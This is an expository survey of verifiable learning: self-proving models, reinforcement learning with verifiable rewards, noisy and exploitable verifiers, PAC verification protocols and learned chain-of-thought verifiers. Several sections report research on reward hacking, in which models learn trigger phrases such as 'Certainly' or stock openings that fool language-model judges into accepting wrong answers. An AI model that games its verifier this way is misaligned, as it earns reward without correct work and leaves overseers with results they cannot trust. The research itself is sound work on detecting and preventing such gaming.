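Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 6.3 million parameters. It started from scratch and saw only GCD problems. The inputs were pairs of numbers up to 10,000, drawn so that each order of magnitude came up about equally often. A test on 1,000 new pairs gave these results:

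| Training | Correctness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's correctness by about one percentage point. With annotations, the share of inputs that the model answered correctly but failed to prove fell from 38.5% to 2.6%. Paradise's 2026 slides report 96.7% instead of 96.0%. The standard error for 1,000 test pairs is about 0.6 percentage points, so this 0.7-point difference could be due to chance alone.

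The paper's figures for RLVF are less consistent. The improvement is from 40% to 79.3% in the text, but the starting point is 48% in the caption of the learning curve. RLVF apparently started from a weaker model than the one with 60.3%, and it added between 30 and 39 points. Its four million iterations ran for a month and four days on a single GPU, while the runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each on the same machine.

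An annotation is a record of intermediate steps that the model writes before its proof. Designers of proof systems keep messages short, so the honest prover sends only the final coefficients. A model trained on such transcripts has to produce −11 immediately after the answer 2, although the extended Euclidean algorithm needs several divisions to find it. Annotated transcripts include those divisions. For 92 and 78 they are:

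| Step | Remainder | Coefficient of 92 | Next quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 78 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Result | 2 | −11 | |

Each remainder equals the coefficient times 92 plus some multiple of 78. For example, 8 = −5 · 92 + 6 · 78. When the model acts as prover, a simple program removes the steps and sends the verifier V only the final pair, −11 and 13, so V and its soundness proof stay the same.

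Amit and colleagues limited the length of the transcripts by keeping only the first T steps. Longer annotations gave higher verifiability. The researchers also checked whether the models merely carried out the written steps. If so, a model with T = 3 could not prove its answer for 92 and 78, which needs five steps. Every model did better than this limit allows, so the models must have learned some way of getting from the last written step to the coefficients. That method could be as simple as performing one or two further divisions internally.

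The number base also has a small effect. The main experiments write integers in base 210, which is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7, so the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by any of these four primes. Charton had found that transformers compute GCDs more accurately in bases with many different prime factors. Amit and colleagues trained models in 68 bases with one to four prime factors and found the same pattern for verifiability, but the differences were only a few percentage points.

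### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Large language models now commonly undergo similar training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and the model receives a reward of 1 or 0. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in November 2024 with Tülu 3, a family of openly released models. According to Paradise, RLVR implements RLVF for Tülu 3, with practical additions such as a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. He notes that RLVR beat direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers, on two mathematics benchmarks and one instruction-following benchmark at 8 billion parameters. Other groups then applied RLVR to medicine and robot manipulation.

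The claim is accurate for the basic training step. RLVF is the policy gradient method, a standard reinforcement learning technique much older than either name, with the verifier's acceptance as the reward. But the verifiers often differ. In mathematics, a typical RLVR checker extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a stored solution. This works only when the solution is already known, so the checker can't help a user with a new question. A model trained this way may become more accurate on average without being able to prove that any particular answer is correct.

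Paradise concedes that few of these verifiers come with a soundness proof, and he lists what RLVF achieves when soundness holds only on average as an open problem. He suggests that the result could be a useful notion, or that models could learn to hack the verifier.

### How a false proof can earn more than an honest one

Suppose a verifier has a bug, so that a certain phrase gets a proof accepted on 95% of inputs, whatever the answer. Consider two models:

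- The honest model gives right answers with valid proofs on 80% of inputs. V rejects its other attempts.
- The cheating model gives a wrong answer to every input and always includes the phrase.

The honest model has an average reward of 0.80, while the cheating model, which is never right, has an average of 0.95. Any method that maximizes acceptance therefore favours the cheating model. This includes RLVF, because its gradient lemma is about acceptance and doesn't assume soundness.

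A sound verifier prevents this. If s = 0.01, the cheating model earns a reward of at most 0.01. By the earlier bound (β − s)/(1 − s), a model with a reward of 0.95 must be right on at least about 94.9% of inputs. Soundness covers all provers, so it also covers every model that training could produce. An error rate measured on the current model's outputs doesn't give this guarantee, because training changes the outputs.

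Whether training finds such a bug in practice is a separate question. The answer depends on what kind of mistakes the verifier makes.

### Verifiers with random errors

The simplest assumption is that mistakes are random. The verifier accepts each right answer with one fixed probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and each wrong answer with another, the false-positive rate (FPR). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed RLVR under this assumption. Their key quantity is Youden's index,

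J = TPR − FPR.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four answers earn 1 and two earn 0, the resulting values are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model is then trained to be more likely to give the answers with positive values and less likely to give the others.

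On average, a right answer's value exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If w is the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly, then in the simplest version of the analysis it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)².

The sign of the right-hand side depends only on J. If J is positive, w falls towards 0 and the model learns, and errors only slow learning down. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If J is zero, w does not change systematically. If J is negative, w rises towards 1 and the model loses whatever ability it had.

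They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write Python programs while adding random errors to the verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The equation also shows how training stalls. If w is 1, the right-hand side is zero and nothing changes. Even with a perfect verifier, the model's accuracy improves over 100 times more slowly on a question it gets right 1% of the time than on one it gets right half the time. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can strengthen ways of reasoning that a model already uses occasionally, but can't reliably create new ones.

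Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tried to correct for errors during training. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Their backward correction replaces the reward r with

(r − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2),

which is about 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. A right answer then earns 0.8 · 1.29 − 0.2 · 0.14 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 · 1.29 − 0.9 · 0.14 ≈ 0, as with a perfect verifier. GRPO's normalization would cancel this change, so the corrected values have to bypass it. A second method, the forward correction, needs only the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. Right answers then average out to zero, and the update pushes the model away from wrong ones.

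In one of the paper's experiments, the verifier's errors depended on how the model formatted its answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. J was therefore at least 0.35 throughout, which should have been enough for learning. Without correction, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. With the backward correction it rose to 31.2%, and with the forward correction to 31.9%. The experiment used one small model and a training run of limited length, but it shows that a positive J doesn't guarantee progress when errors aren't random.

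Cai and colleagues also compared two real verifiers, a rule-based checker of final answers and a small language model acting as judge. All four models they trained had lower average scores after training with the judge than after training with the rules. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, scored 12.6% before training, 15.9% after training with the rules and 8.7% after training with the judge. Language-model judges can be easy to fool. Cai and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which an opening like "Let's solve this problem step by step" got judges to accept 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers. Rule-based checkers tend instead to reject correct answers, such as 12/36 when the stored answer is 1/3.

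### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A real verifier's mistakes usually follow a pattern, and a model can learn to use or avoid it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such patterns in a perfect verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The planted errors affected the reward, while the original verifier kept track of how many answers were really right. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters:

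| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a certain format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

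Wrongly rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm because the models stopped using the format that was being rejected. Accepting wrong answers was more damaging. When the verifier allowed near misses, it accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

The two trigger words produced different results because they came with different habits. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and otherwise worked through the sum mostly as before. With "python", they began to write Python-like code, which they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number. Training had reinforced this habit, which interfered with the arithmetic. For the sum above, one model answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

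The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even if the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers. When they compared two error patterns, the one with the strictly higher error rate led only to a plateau, while the other led to collapse.

This fits the theory of Rad and colleagues if J is allowed to change. Suppose V accepts 80% of right answers, 5% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of answers with a trigger phrase. If the phrase appears in 1% of the model's wrong answers, then FPR = 0.99 · 0.05 + 0.01 · 0.95 ≈ 0.06 and J ≈ 0.74, so the verifier looks good. But answers with the phrase get more reward than right answers, so training makes them more common. When all wrong answers contain the phrase, FPR is 0.95 and J is −0.15. The soundness error would have revealed the problem from the start, because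 it is defined for the best possible prover, and a prover that always uses the phrase gets any wrong answer accepted with probability 0.95.

Planted triggers are designed to be easy to learn, and the flaws of ordinary verifiers may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with program test suites that let some incorrect solutions through. During training, the share of these false acceptances fell in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up run twice as long. These results match the prediction for a positive J, except that Rad and colleagues would expect the false acceptances to disappear eventually.

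However, the averages hid the fact that close to half of the reward the suites gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated on tasks that code analysis could have identified in advance. A model can therefore pass an overall comparison after training even if it was repeatedly rewarded for faulty solutions to a particular group of tasks.

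## Proving that a model is accurate on average

Developers often claim that a model is accurate in general, but a proof of one answer does not address that claim. The lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) give the example of a company that offers a model for a million dollars. The company supposedly collected good data and trained the model well, and the model reaches 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer has to decide whether to accept the offer.

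In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) modelled this situation as an interactive proof, which they call PAC verification. The seller is the prover, and the buyer is a verifier with a little data of its own. Verification is worthwhile only if it takes the buyer fewer resources than training a model from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues mainly measure these resources by the number of labelled examples (inputs together with their labels).

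### The definition

Let D be a distribution over labelled examples (x, y), where the input x follows μ and the label y is 0 or 1. A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts the label from the input. Its loss is its probability of error:

L(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ], for (x, y) ∼ D.

The two parties agree on a class H of hypotheses, such as all decision trees of a certain size. L(H) is the lowest loss that hypotheses in H can reach. A hypothesis h is ε-good if its loss L(h) is at most L(H) + ε. If the best decision tree errs on 12% of inputs and ε is 0.03, any hypothesis that errs on at most 15% is ε-good.

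The verifier V doesn't know D and can only draw examples from it. After talking to the prover, V outputs either a hypothesis or "reject". For every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ, two conditions must hold:

- **Completeness.** With the honest prover, V outputs an ε-good hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness.** With any prover, V outputs a hypothesis that is not ε-good with probability at most δ.

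Here δ bounds both the completeness error and the soundness error, so it replaces s. Completeness can't be perfect because even an honest prover may draw an unlucky sample. Soundness is still a per-instance guarantee against provers with unlimited computing power, but the instance is now a whole distribution, which V can't read in full.

### Why a held-out test is not enough

V can estimate the loss of one fixed hypothesis in the same way as a model's verifiability, with about 1/ε² fresh examples. L(H) is harder to estimate because it depends on every hypothesis in the class. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a loss of 15% could be extremely good or very poor compared with the rest of H. A held-out test can't distinguish these cases, since it measures the same loss in both. A loss of 15% is close to the best possible if 14% of the labels are noise that nothing can predict, but it is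 a bad result if the labels follow a simple rule in H that the seller missed.

A rival could refute the claim that no hypothesis in H does much better by showing V one that does, but there is no equally obvious way to prove the claim. The same is true of the claim that no route passes through every town, which a single such route would refute.

This difficulty disappears if V knows in advance that H contains a perfect hypothesis. Then L(H) is zero, and V only has to check that the proposed hypothesis has a loss of at most ε. Learning such a hypothesis without help takes at least on the order of d/ε examples. Here d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of the class's flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible combination. The number of examples needed for checking does not depend on d, so the gap between learning and checking grows without limit as d increases.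 In the agnostic case, which does not assume a perfect hypothesis, learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples.

Cryptographic protocols can prove that a company ran a certain training program correctly, but this doesn't prove that the resulting model is accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the training data may have been skewed, and that a correct run on good data can still produce a poor model. The buyer could supply the data instead. In a general protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024), the verifier V draws a full training sample and sends it to the prover. The prover returns a hypothesis and proves that it is close to the best in the hypothesis class H on that sample. V doesn't have to search for the hypothesis, but it needs as many labelled examples as it would to learn alone.

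### Certificates of loss

To save examples as well, Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover send a certificate of loss, a short message that helps V confirm that every hypothesis in H has a high loss. Take a blood test with results between 0 and 1, and let H contain all rules of the form "predict illness if the result is at least t". The prover wants to show that every such rule is wrong for at least 10% of patients. It names the points 0.4 and 0.6 and claims that

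- 10% of all patients are ill and have a result below 0.4, and
- 10% of all patients are healthy and have a result of 0.6 or more.

If t is 0.4 or higher, the rule misses all the ill patients in question. If t is lower than 0.4, it wrongly predicts illness for all the healthy ones. Either way, it is wrong for at least 10% of patients. By estimating two percentages, V can therefore rule out an error rate below 10% for every possible value of t, of which there are infinitely many.

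With these certificates, the prover can always certify half of the best rule's loss, but sometimes no more than that. V therefore accepts hypotheses with up to about twice the certified loss, and the guarantee weakens to L(h) ≤ 2 · L(H) + ε. In the example, a rule that is wrong for 20% of patients would pass.

The certificate does not reduce the number of examples needed when there is only one threshold, because a single threshold is also easy to learn. It does when there are d groups of patients, each with its own threshold. The certificate then contains 2d percentages, and estimating them all separately would take on the order of d examples. V instead uses an identity test, which checks whether a sample fits a fully specified distribution. Such tests can work by counting coincidences, which are pairs of draws with the same outcome. If n outcomes are equally likely, two draws match with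 probability 1/n, and they match more often if some outcomes are more common than others. Coincidences become frequent after about √n draws, which is why 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

The verifier's sample therefore grows with √d instead of d. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that without a prover, even the weaker guarantee with the factor of 2 takes at least on the order of d/log d examples, so the saving comes from the prover. But their bound on the verifier's sample is proportional to √d/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors too, this is smaller than the d/ε² examples of ordinary learning only if d is above 100 million.

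*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) gives a better protocol for a related class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis predicts 1 on up to d intervals between 0 and 1, and predicts 0 elsewhere.

1. The prover divides the range from 0 to 1 into d/ε pieces that each contain the same share of the data. It sends V the pieces and the share of each label in them.
2. V runs an identity test to check this summary against its own examples.
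3. If the summary passes, it contains enough information to find an ε-good union of intervals.

This protocol achieves the original guarantee without the factor of 2. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the bounds give these sample sizes when constants and logarithms are left out:

| Who | Bound | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a prover | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Verifier | √d/ε^2.5 | about 32,000 |
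| Honest prover | d²/ε⁴ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

V needs about 3% of the examples that it would need to learn alone, but the honest prover needs a million times as many as a learner, because V's test might reject a summary that isn't very accurate. The seller therefore has to collect far more data to prove that the model is good than to train it, although a better protocol might reduce the amount.

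### Hiding known labels among unknown ones

Labels are often much harder to get than inputs. A hospital may have millions of scans but few specialist diagnoses. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues propose query delegation. They assume that every input has one definite label and that the prover can look up any input's label.

1. V obtains k labelled examples and a much larger number of unlabelled inputs.
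2. It shuffles all the inputs together and sends them to the prover without any labels.
3. The prover returns a label for each input.
4. V compares the k labels it already knows. If any of them differs, it rejects. Otherwise, it trains a hypothesis on all the labels.

The prover can't tell which inputs V will check. V needs k = 4 · ln(2/δ)/ε labelled examples, rounded up. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 424, whatever the VC dimension d. A prover that gives wrong labels to more than 1.25% of the inputs escapes detection with probability below 0.5%. Fewer wrong labels may go unnoticed, but they can't push the result's loss more than ε above the best loss. For d = 10,000, learning without a prover would take on the order of four million labelled examples.

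V still has to do the training, and the proof assumes an algorithm that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a sample. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that does this for large neural networks.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the same trick for Fourier-sparse functions, which are sums of a few simple parity patterns and include many decision trees. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn these functions from random examples alone, but a learner that chooses which inputs to ask about can learn them efficiently. In the protocol, the prover answers questions about inputs that V chooses, including a random subset for which V already knows the answers. The protocol covers only uniformly distributed inputs with definite labels.

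### Limits on the saving

Sometimes a prover hardly helps. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class over 2d² inputs in which every hypothesis predicts 0 on exactly half of the inputs and 1 on the rest. If the true label is always 1, the best hypothesis predicts 0 on inputs that rarely occur.

Suppose that only half of the inputs occur, but a dishonest prover behaves as if all of them were equally common. If V has far fewer than d examples, it will hardly ever see the same input twice, so its sample looks the same as one drawn from all the inputs. Many different halves would fit that sample and require different hypotheses, so V can't tell whether the prover's hypothesis is good. V needs on the order of d examples, and learning without a prover takes only a logarithmic factor more.

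This result applies to proper verification, in which V may output only members of H. Without that restriction, the prover could propose "always predict 1", and V could easily confirm that the rule makes no errors.

Mutreja and Shafer later proved a limit for every class. To verify a class of VC dimension d, V needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, so a prover can reduce the number at most from d to √d. The proof uses d inputs to which the class can assign any combination of labels, and compares two situations:

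- The labels are fair coin tosses, and every hypothesis has a loss of 50%.
- The labels follow a hidden pattern slightly more often than not, and the hypothesis that matches the pattern has a loss of 50% minus ε.

In the second situation, a dishonest prover could pretend to be in the first and present a useless hypothesis as the best possible. V has to distinguish the two situations using its own examples, and an earlier result by Paninski shows that this takes on the order of √d/ε² examples. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion and ε = 0.05, that is about 12.6 million labelled examples, up to a constant factor.

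The limit applies only if the protocol must work for all distributions, including those with noisy labels. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if every input has a definite label and V may accept hypotheses from outside H, the prover can send the true labelling rule. V then needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to check it. The remaining obstacle is that the prover may be unable to find the rule or describe it briefly.

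*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is nearly equivalent to a form of identity testing, at least when the honest prover knows the input distribution exactly. This is one reason identity tests appear in both the protocols and the lower bound.

### Certificates that any user can check

PAC verification compares a model with the best member of a class, but many popular training methods have not been proven to get close to the best. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define verification relative to a particular algorithm A. The prover must convince V that the loss of h is at most ε above the average loss of A's output. The comparison is with A's average because V has less data than A needs and can't determine how well any single run of A did.

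An interactive protocol also requires the developer to answer new questions from every buyer, and the buyers may have different kinds of data. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes the interaction. The developer publishes a model with a certificate once, and any user can check both against examples from their own distribution. If the check succeeds, the model is valid for that user's distribution with high probability, even if the developer trained it on different data. The developer can count on acceptance only by users whose distribution matches its own.

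The method covers statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through queries for averages, answered to within τ. Gradient descent is one example, since each step uses the average gradient of the loss. Each query depends on the earlier answers, so if a learner keeps reusing the same data, its later queries become fitted to chance features of that data. Learning therefore requires many examples, and the best known methods need about √k/τ² of them for k queries.

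The certificate lists all k answers. A user can replay the algorithm with these answers and see every question before looking at their own data. Because the questions don't depend on that data, one sample is enough to check all the answers, and its size grows only with log k. With a million questions and τ = 0.05, a learner needs on the order of 400,000 examples. If the questions are fixed in advance, about 3,800 examples are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate a million averages of values between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

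The user still has to replay the whole algorithm, so this saves data but not computing time. For algorithms that use random numbers, Ngo and Kim's proof assumes an idealized hash function and covers only provers with limited computing power. They also show that in this setting, proving that a model is close to the best in a class of VC dimension d requires a number of questions that grows exponentially with √d. The certificates are therefore more promising for proving that a model is as good as one a particular algorithm would have produced.

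### Two competing provers

Buyers often want to know only which of two models is better. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study this question with two provers, at least one of them honest. Their example is software such as AlphaFold that predicts how proteins interact. True labels are expensive because checking one prediction may require making and purifying the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

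Without provers, comparing the two models' losses to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 true labels. With one prover and hidden known labels, V needs about 100 of its own. With two provers, it needs only one:

1. V draws random inputs and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the true label and both models' predictions for every input.
3. If the reports differ, V picks one difference and checks that value itself.
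4. V ignores the prover that got it wrong and uses the other one's report to choose the better model.

One of the reports comes from an honest prover, which never reports a wrong value, so if the reports agree, they are correct. If they disagree, a single check exposes the dishonest prover.

The method can also distinguish between two models that are almost equally good. If they differ on one input in a million, a random sample would need about a million inputs to contain one such case. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol in which the provers help V draw inputs only from the cases where the models differ, and one dishonest prover can't distort the sample. V then chooses a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. If the better model errs on ten inputs in a million and ε is 0.1, the chosen model errs on at most eleven.

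To achieve this precision, the provers in general need running time that grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable under standard assumptions about hard problems. V must also know the input distribution and be able to obtain the true label of any input it chooses.

Assuming that one prover is honest requires less than trusting a particular company, but it gives up the usual soundness, which holds against all provers. Two provers that agree on the same false report can deceive the verifier. Canetti and colleagues argue that the guarantees often seem to hold even if both provers act in their own interest, as long as their interests are opposed, as with two developers who each promote their own model.

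### What a benchmark score would then mean

Suppose a developer claims that its model scores 90%. An independent tester can check this without a prover by drawing fresh examples after the developer has fixed the model. The order matters because the statistical bounds fail if the model was trained or selected using the test questions. PAC verification would also show that no other model in a stated class scores much above 90% on the same distribution. This would help Shafer's buyer, who can easily confirm that the model scores 80% but doesn't know whether a better-trained model of the same type would reach 95%.

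Both results guarantee only average accuracy over D, so a model proved 99% accurate can still be wrong on a particular question. The error probability δ also differs from the soundness error of a single answer, because if V approves a bad model by chance, that one mistake affects everyone who uses the model. When a verifier checks each answer with fresh random coins, the risk of error is separate for each answer.

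A developer of a Self-Proving model could report its verifiability instead of its accuracy. If the soundness error is zero, a verifiability of 30% means that users can be certain of about 3,000 out of 10,000 answers. Verifiability can be much lower than accuracy, as it was for Amit and colleagues' GCD model without annotations. It is more useful than accuracy to someone who has to rely on a particular answer, but less useful to someone who asks many questions and can tolerate occasional errors.

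## Learning a verifier for step-by-step reasoning

Every verifier so far that came with a soundness proof was a hand-written program. But language models mostly reason in ordinary language, and nobody knows how to write a program that reliably checks an argument in English. Translating the argument into Lean brings back the formalization gap. Developers therefore also train verifiers on examples of good and bad reasoning. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) asked how many examples this takes and what the resulting verifier can guarantee. They use Valiant's PAC framework, with the verifier as the rule to be learned.

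### Traces and faulty steps

A reasoning trace consists of a problem x and a sequence of steps that a prover offers as its solution. A verifier h reads the problem and the steps up to some point. It outputs YES if the last of these steps follows from what came before and NO if it doesn't. To check a whole trace, we run h on the first step, then on the first two steps, and so on. If every output is YES, h accepts the trace. Otherwise, the first NO marks the first faulty step.

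Suppose the problem is to solve 3(y − 2) = 12, and the prover sends these steps:

1. 3y − 6 = 12
2. 3y = 6
3. y = 2

A correct verifier outputs YES for step 1 and NO for step 2, because adding 6 to both sides gives 18 on the right. Step 3 follows from step 2, but h may output anything under the definition once the trace contains a faulty step. The verifier sends no queries, so the trace is the prover's only message.

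The learner starts with a class H of n candidate verifiers, such as all possible settings of a neural network's parameters. For most of their results, Balcan and colleagues assume that one candidate, h*, judges every step correctly, but the learner doesn't know which one.

### The simple verifier

For the simplest kind of verifier, the learner sees m random traces from a distribution D over problems and traces. Some are correct and some are faulty, and an expert has marked the first faulty step in each faulty one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned verifier should make a mistake on at most a fraction ε of new traces from D. Stopping too early, stopping too late and missing a fault altogether all count as mistakes. The number of traces that is enough for this is

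m = (ln n + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The learner outputs any candidate that judges all m traces correctly. At least one exists, since h* always does this. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of traces judges m random traces correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most n such candidates, so the probability that any of them judges all m traces correctly is at most n · e^(−εm). For the stated m, this bound equals δ.

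With a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (13.8 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,700 traces. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 more. For an infinite class with VC dimension d, Balcan and colleagues replace ln n by d · log T, where T is the maximum number of steps, so the number of traces needed grows slowly with their length. A neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 32 billion settings, for which the finite-class formula gives about 2.2 trillion traces. The theorem doesn't explain why neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require.

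### When the prover adapts

Suppose the learned verifier's only flaw is that it overlooks division by zero. If 1% of the traces from D contain this mistake, the verifier has an error of 1%, as guaranteed. Now suppose a prover argues that 0 · 5 = 0 · 7, since both equal 0, and then divides both sides by 0 to get 5 = 7. The same argument works for any two numbers, so this prover can make the verifier accept every false equation between numbers. The verifier is wrong on all of this prover's traces, although its error on D is still 1%.

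The guarantee weakens when a new prover changes the distribution of traces. If no trace is more than r times as common under the new prover as under D, the verifier's error is at most r · ε. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 10% when r is 10, and 100% when r is 100, which guarantees nothing. There is no bound for traces that never occur under D.

This can happen even if the prover isn't malicious. Balcan and colleagues point out that a model told that its fifth step is faulty will naturally replace that step and try again. The new trace no longer comes from D, so the verifier's feedback can cause the shift. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually, as happened with the trigger phrases in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

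In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed this with a verifier that nobody had sabotaged. Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on fixed data but worse as a training signal. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether a final answer matches a stored solution. On a fixed test set of answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%. They then used it alongside the rule-based checker to train a 7-billion-parameter model. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply, while the reward according to GPT-4o, whose verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators, fell steeply. The best model from this run averaged 55.6% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for training with the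 same verifier before fine-tuning.

Another verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, showed no such gap between its rewards and GPT-4o's. That is encouraging, but it comes from one prover in one training run. Huang and colleagues also found that the original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier was easy to fool in deliberate tests, even though the model in training had not exploited this. They suspect that the model was too weak to find the flaws. A test on D doesn't measure whether a learned reward is reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will move toward, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as the general requirement.

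### The trustable verifier

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, in which only the problems are random. Let μ be the distribution of problems. A trustable verifier h has to satisfy

Pr[ h accepts every reference solution to x and no faulty trace for x ] ≥ 1 − ε, for x ∼ μ.

If ε is 0.01, then on at least 99% of problems the verifier accepts no faulty trace, even if the prover studies the verifier, adapts to its feedback and tries again any number of times. On the remaining problems, the verifier may accept any trace, so someone who can choose the problem may still defeat it. Soundness in an interactive proof, by contrast, holds for every input. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that reliable deduction requires exact learning, which means being correct on all inputs. Balcan and colleagues consider trustable verifiers a step in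 this direction because they withstand any change in the traces, though not a change in the problems.

How much data the learner needs depends on the reference solutions. Suppose first that each problem has only a few correct solutions and that the learner sees all of them for each of m random problems. It can then construct faulty traces itself by following a reference solution up to some point and taking a step that no reference solution takes there. If there are 1,000 possible steps and the only solution has ten, this gives 10 · 999 = 9,990 faulty beginnings. Each of the roughly 10³⁰ faulty traces of that length starts with one of these beginnings, and a verifier that rejects the first wrong step rejects the whole trace.

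The learner again outputs any candidate that makes no mistake on these examples. The proof is the same as for the simple verifier, with problems in place of traces. A candidate that fails on more than a fraction ε of problems makes no mistake on m random problems with probability at most e^(−εm), so (ln n + ln(1/δ))/ε problems are enough. For a million candidates, that is again about 1,700 problems.

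In return, the verifier has to reject everything outside the reference solutions. In the earlier example, dividing both sides by 3 correctly gives y − 2 = 4. But if the only reference solution begins by multiplying out the brackets, the learner will treat the division as faulty.

A verifier of this kind can also be used to solve the problems. Suppose a Sudoku has only one solution and each step fills in the next cell, starting from the top left. The verifier has to reject the first wrong digit, even if that digit doesn't yet clash with any other. Anyone could then solve the puzzle by trying up to nine digits in each cell and keeping the one the verifier accepts, which takes at most 729 attempts. Balcan and colleagues show that with one reference solution per problem and a small set of steps, learning to verify is equivalent to learning to generate solutions, so the verifier is no longer weaker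 than the prover.

Balcan and colleagues avoid this with a weaker condition, overall soundness, which only requires the verifier to reject faulty traces that are complete. For a Sudoku, the verifier can wait until the grid is full and then check the rows, columns and boxes. They prove, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that checking complete solutions can be easy even when no efficient program can find them.

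Constructing the faulty examples also requires the set of possible steps to be finite and, in practice, small. Sudoku meets this condition, but if a step is a sentence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible steps. The number of problems needed for learning stays the same, but the learner can't go through all the wrong steps for even one of them.

### One reference solution out of many

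Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in how they are written. For such questions, Balcan and colleagues give the learner one random correct solution per problem and no faulty traces. The learner discards every candidate verifier that rejects any of these solutions. The verifier it outputs accepts a trace only if all the remaining candidates accept it.

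The learner never discards h*, because h* accepts all correct solutions. Any trace that the learned verifier accepts is therefore one that h* accepts too. Since h* accepts no faulty traces, the verifier has zero soundness error on every problem and against every prover. This holds even without training examples, but the examples let the verifier accept more than just the traces that all the candidates accept.

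For at least 1 − ε of problems, the verifier is guaranteed to accept at least 1 − η of the correct solutions, weighted by how often the reference solver produces each one. The verifier may therefore reject most of the correct solutions from a language model that solves problems in a different style.

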